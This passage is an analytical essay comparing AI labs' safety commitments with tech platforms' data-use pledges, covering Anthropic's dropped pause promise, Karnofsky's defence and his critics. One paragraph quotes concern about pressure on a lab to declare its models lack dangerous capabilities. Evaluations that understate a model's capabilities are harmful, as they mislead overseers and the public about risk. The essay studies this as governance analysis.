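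Competition also affects data pledges and safety commitments differently. If a Zoom rival trains on its own customers' meetings, Zoom's customers are no worse off, and Zoom can advertise the difference. But if a rival lab releases a dangerous AI model, everyone may suffer, including the customers of a lab that paused. Rivals therefore make a safety promise harder to keep and reduce the good it does. Data-use pledges had no equivalent of the competitor condition, though GitHub defended its new default as normal in the industry.

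Other differences make safety commitments more likely to last than data pledges. A catastrophe would harm the company that caused it, whereas Anthropic could train on users' conversations without comparable danger to itself. Many people also joined labs because they worry about the technology. Google's pledge on weapons, made in response to a staff protest, lasted almost seven years. In March 2026, Anthropic published new rules that gave employees more ways to report possible violations of its policy and let them ask informally about a possible violation.

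Employees don't always favour caution, though. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman. Employees may also profit from a faster release. Oliver Habryka, a critic quoted by thezvi, said the senior Anthropic staff who had vouched for the company's policy were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

Labs can also say that they announced their safety commitments as provisional. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that risk governance should be "iterative". But it also described that document as "a public commitment", and only its announcement of version 3.0 calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in the opening sentence. A platform's change clause also makes its promises provisional, and users still feel misled when the company relies on it. Warning people that a promise may change makes the change more honest without making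 the promise more durable.

### An early forecast and a defence

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that labs' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, the investors and computing providers who pay for training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns, so even a lab that starts out caring about safety has to behave like any other profit-maximising company. They cited Meta, which had no such policy and had not suffered for it, as evidence that the public would not enforce these policies. They did not base their argument on data-use pledges.

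Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That is a good result for a forecast about the lab with the strongest reputation for safety, though "easily" was an exaggeration, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year. Hermle and Leicht's reasoning also doesn't explain why Anthropic defied the Pentagon when doing so risked billions, or why OpenAI gave Astra the stricter rating. Meta published a framework seven months after their article, so it was apparently under some pressure to have one.

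Hermle and Leicht also feared that laws based on these policies would be weaker than laws written from scratch. California, New York and the European Union did base laws on them. Gallagher argues that the American laws turned out much as Hermle and Leicht feared, because companies still write the rules they have to follow.

Karnofsky thinks a safety policy shouldn't be judged by how tightly it binds. He mainly argues that nobody knows enough about future AI to write the right rule years in advance, and that a wrong rule can waste effort or do harm. Anthropic's old policy implied that the company would have to protect its most capable models from state-backed thieves. He thought models might cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, while rivals continued.

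He also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but he worried that it would grow.

Karnofsky wants policies to have force. He thinks the old policy worked best when it set an ambitious but achievable goal, and gives the example of Anthropic's defences against people who try to get help with chemical or biological weapons. That work needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate, and he believes it would not have succeeded without a public target. In his view, the old policy motivated people mainly because everyone at the company knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support. He concedes that the fear of embarrassment is a weaker incentive than the threat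 of having to stop training, but still thinks it is strong. He accepts that changing a policy should take some effort, but wants critics to ask whether the change is good instead of assuming that any loosening is bad.

The point about honest assessment is the strongest of these, and it has no parallel among the platforms. A lab has to judge its own model before its rule applies, while Adobe knows whether it trains on customers' files without having to measure anything.

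The argument about uncertainty is weaker. Kydland and Prescott argue that even well-informed, well-intentioned people get worse results by deciding case by case when others act on what they expect those decisions to be. They would let rules change, but slowly except in an emergency. A two-year delay would be far too long in AI, but Anthropic could have announced its new policy three months before it took effect. Karnofsky considered the change urgent because the old rules were distorting people's work every day. But after a year of preparation, waiting another three months seems reasonable to give employees, customers and governments time to respond.

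Karnofsky's critics mainly object to what people at Anthropic had said earlier. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always presented these policies mainly as a route to regulation, and had discussed escape clauses. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended the old policy in public, said that the policy's success had depended on regulation that now looked very unlikely.

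Supporters disagreed about what the policies were for. Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. But an early advocate wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if protective measures weren't ready. So outsiders who took the pause seriously read the policy much as some of its supporters did. The same advocate also warned that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Williams and Freund think people may now have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments, and that the company can rebuild trust only by keeping them.

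### How much can so few cases predict?

Reporters write about companies that change their promises and rarely about companies that keep them. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that 100 companies make a pledge and 80 keep it. The press covers 15 of the 20 that change it and two of the 80 that keep it. Someone who relied on the news would see 15 changes in 17 cases, or 88%, when the true rate was 20%. The nine platform disputes compared earlier all made the news, so they can show how companies behave once a dispute begins, but not how often pledges fail.

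News coverage can also undercount breaches, because well-hidden ones go unreported. OkCupid shared its users' photos in 2014, and the FTC's settlement came in 2026. xAI's case came to light partly because anyone could compare its numerical limit with a test score. A lab with vaguer rules might break them without anyone noticing, while labs that report their own lapses, as Anthropic did, will tend to look worst.

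The safety record also comes from only a few companies, and they influence one another. Many labs modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added competitor conditions within about two months of each other. If two labs loosen similar clauses, they may be responding to the same pressure, or one may be copying the other, so they don't count as independent confirmations. The five predictions are also weaker evidence because anyone who derives them in late 2026 already knows how most of the cases turned out.

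The study of the White House commitments by Jennifer Wang and colleagues avoids some of these problems because it started from a fixed list of promises and checked every company that had signed. The average score was middling, so it doesn't show that companies ignore such promises or that they reliably keep them, and the study measured only what companies disclosed. A better test would be to list every commitment in the current frameworks of the 12 companies that have them, note which are likely to become expensive to keep soon, and check in two years which remain.
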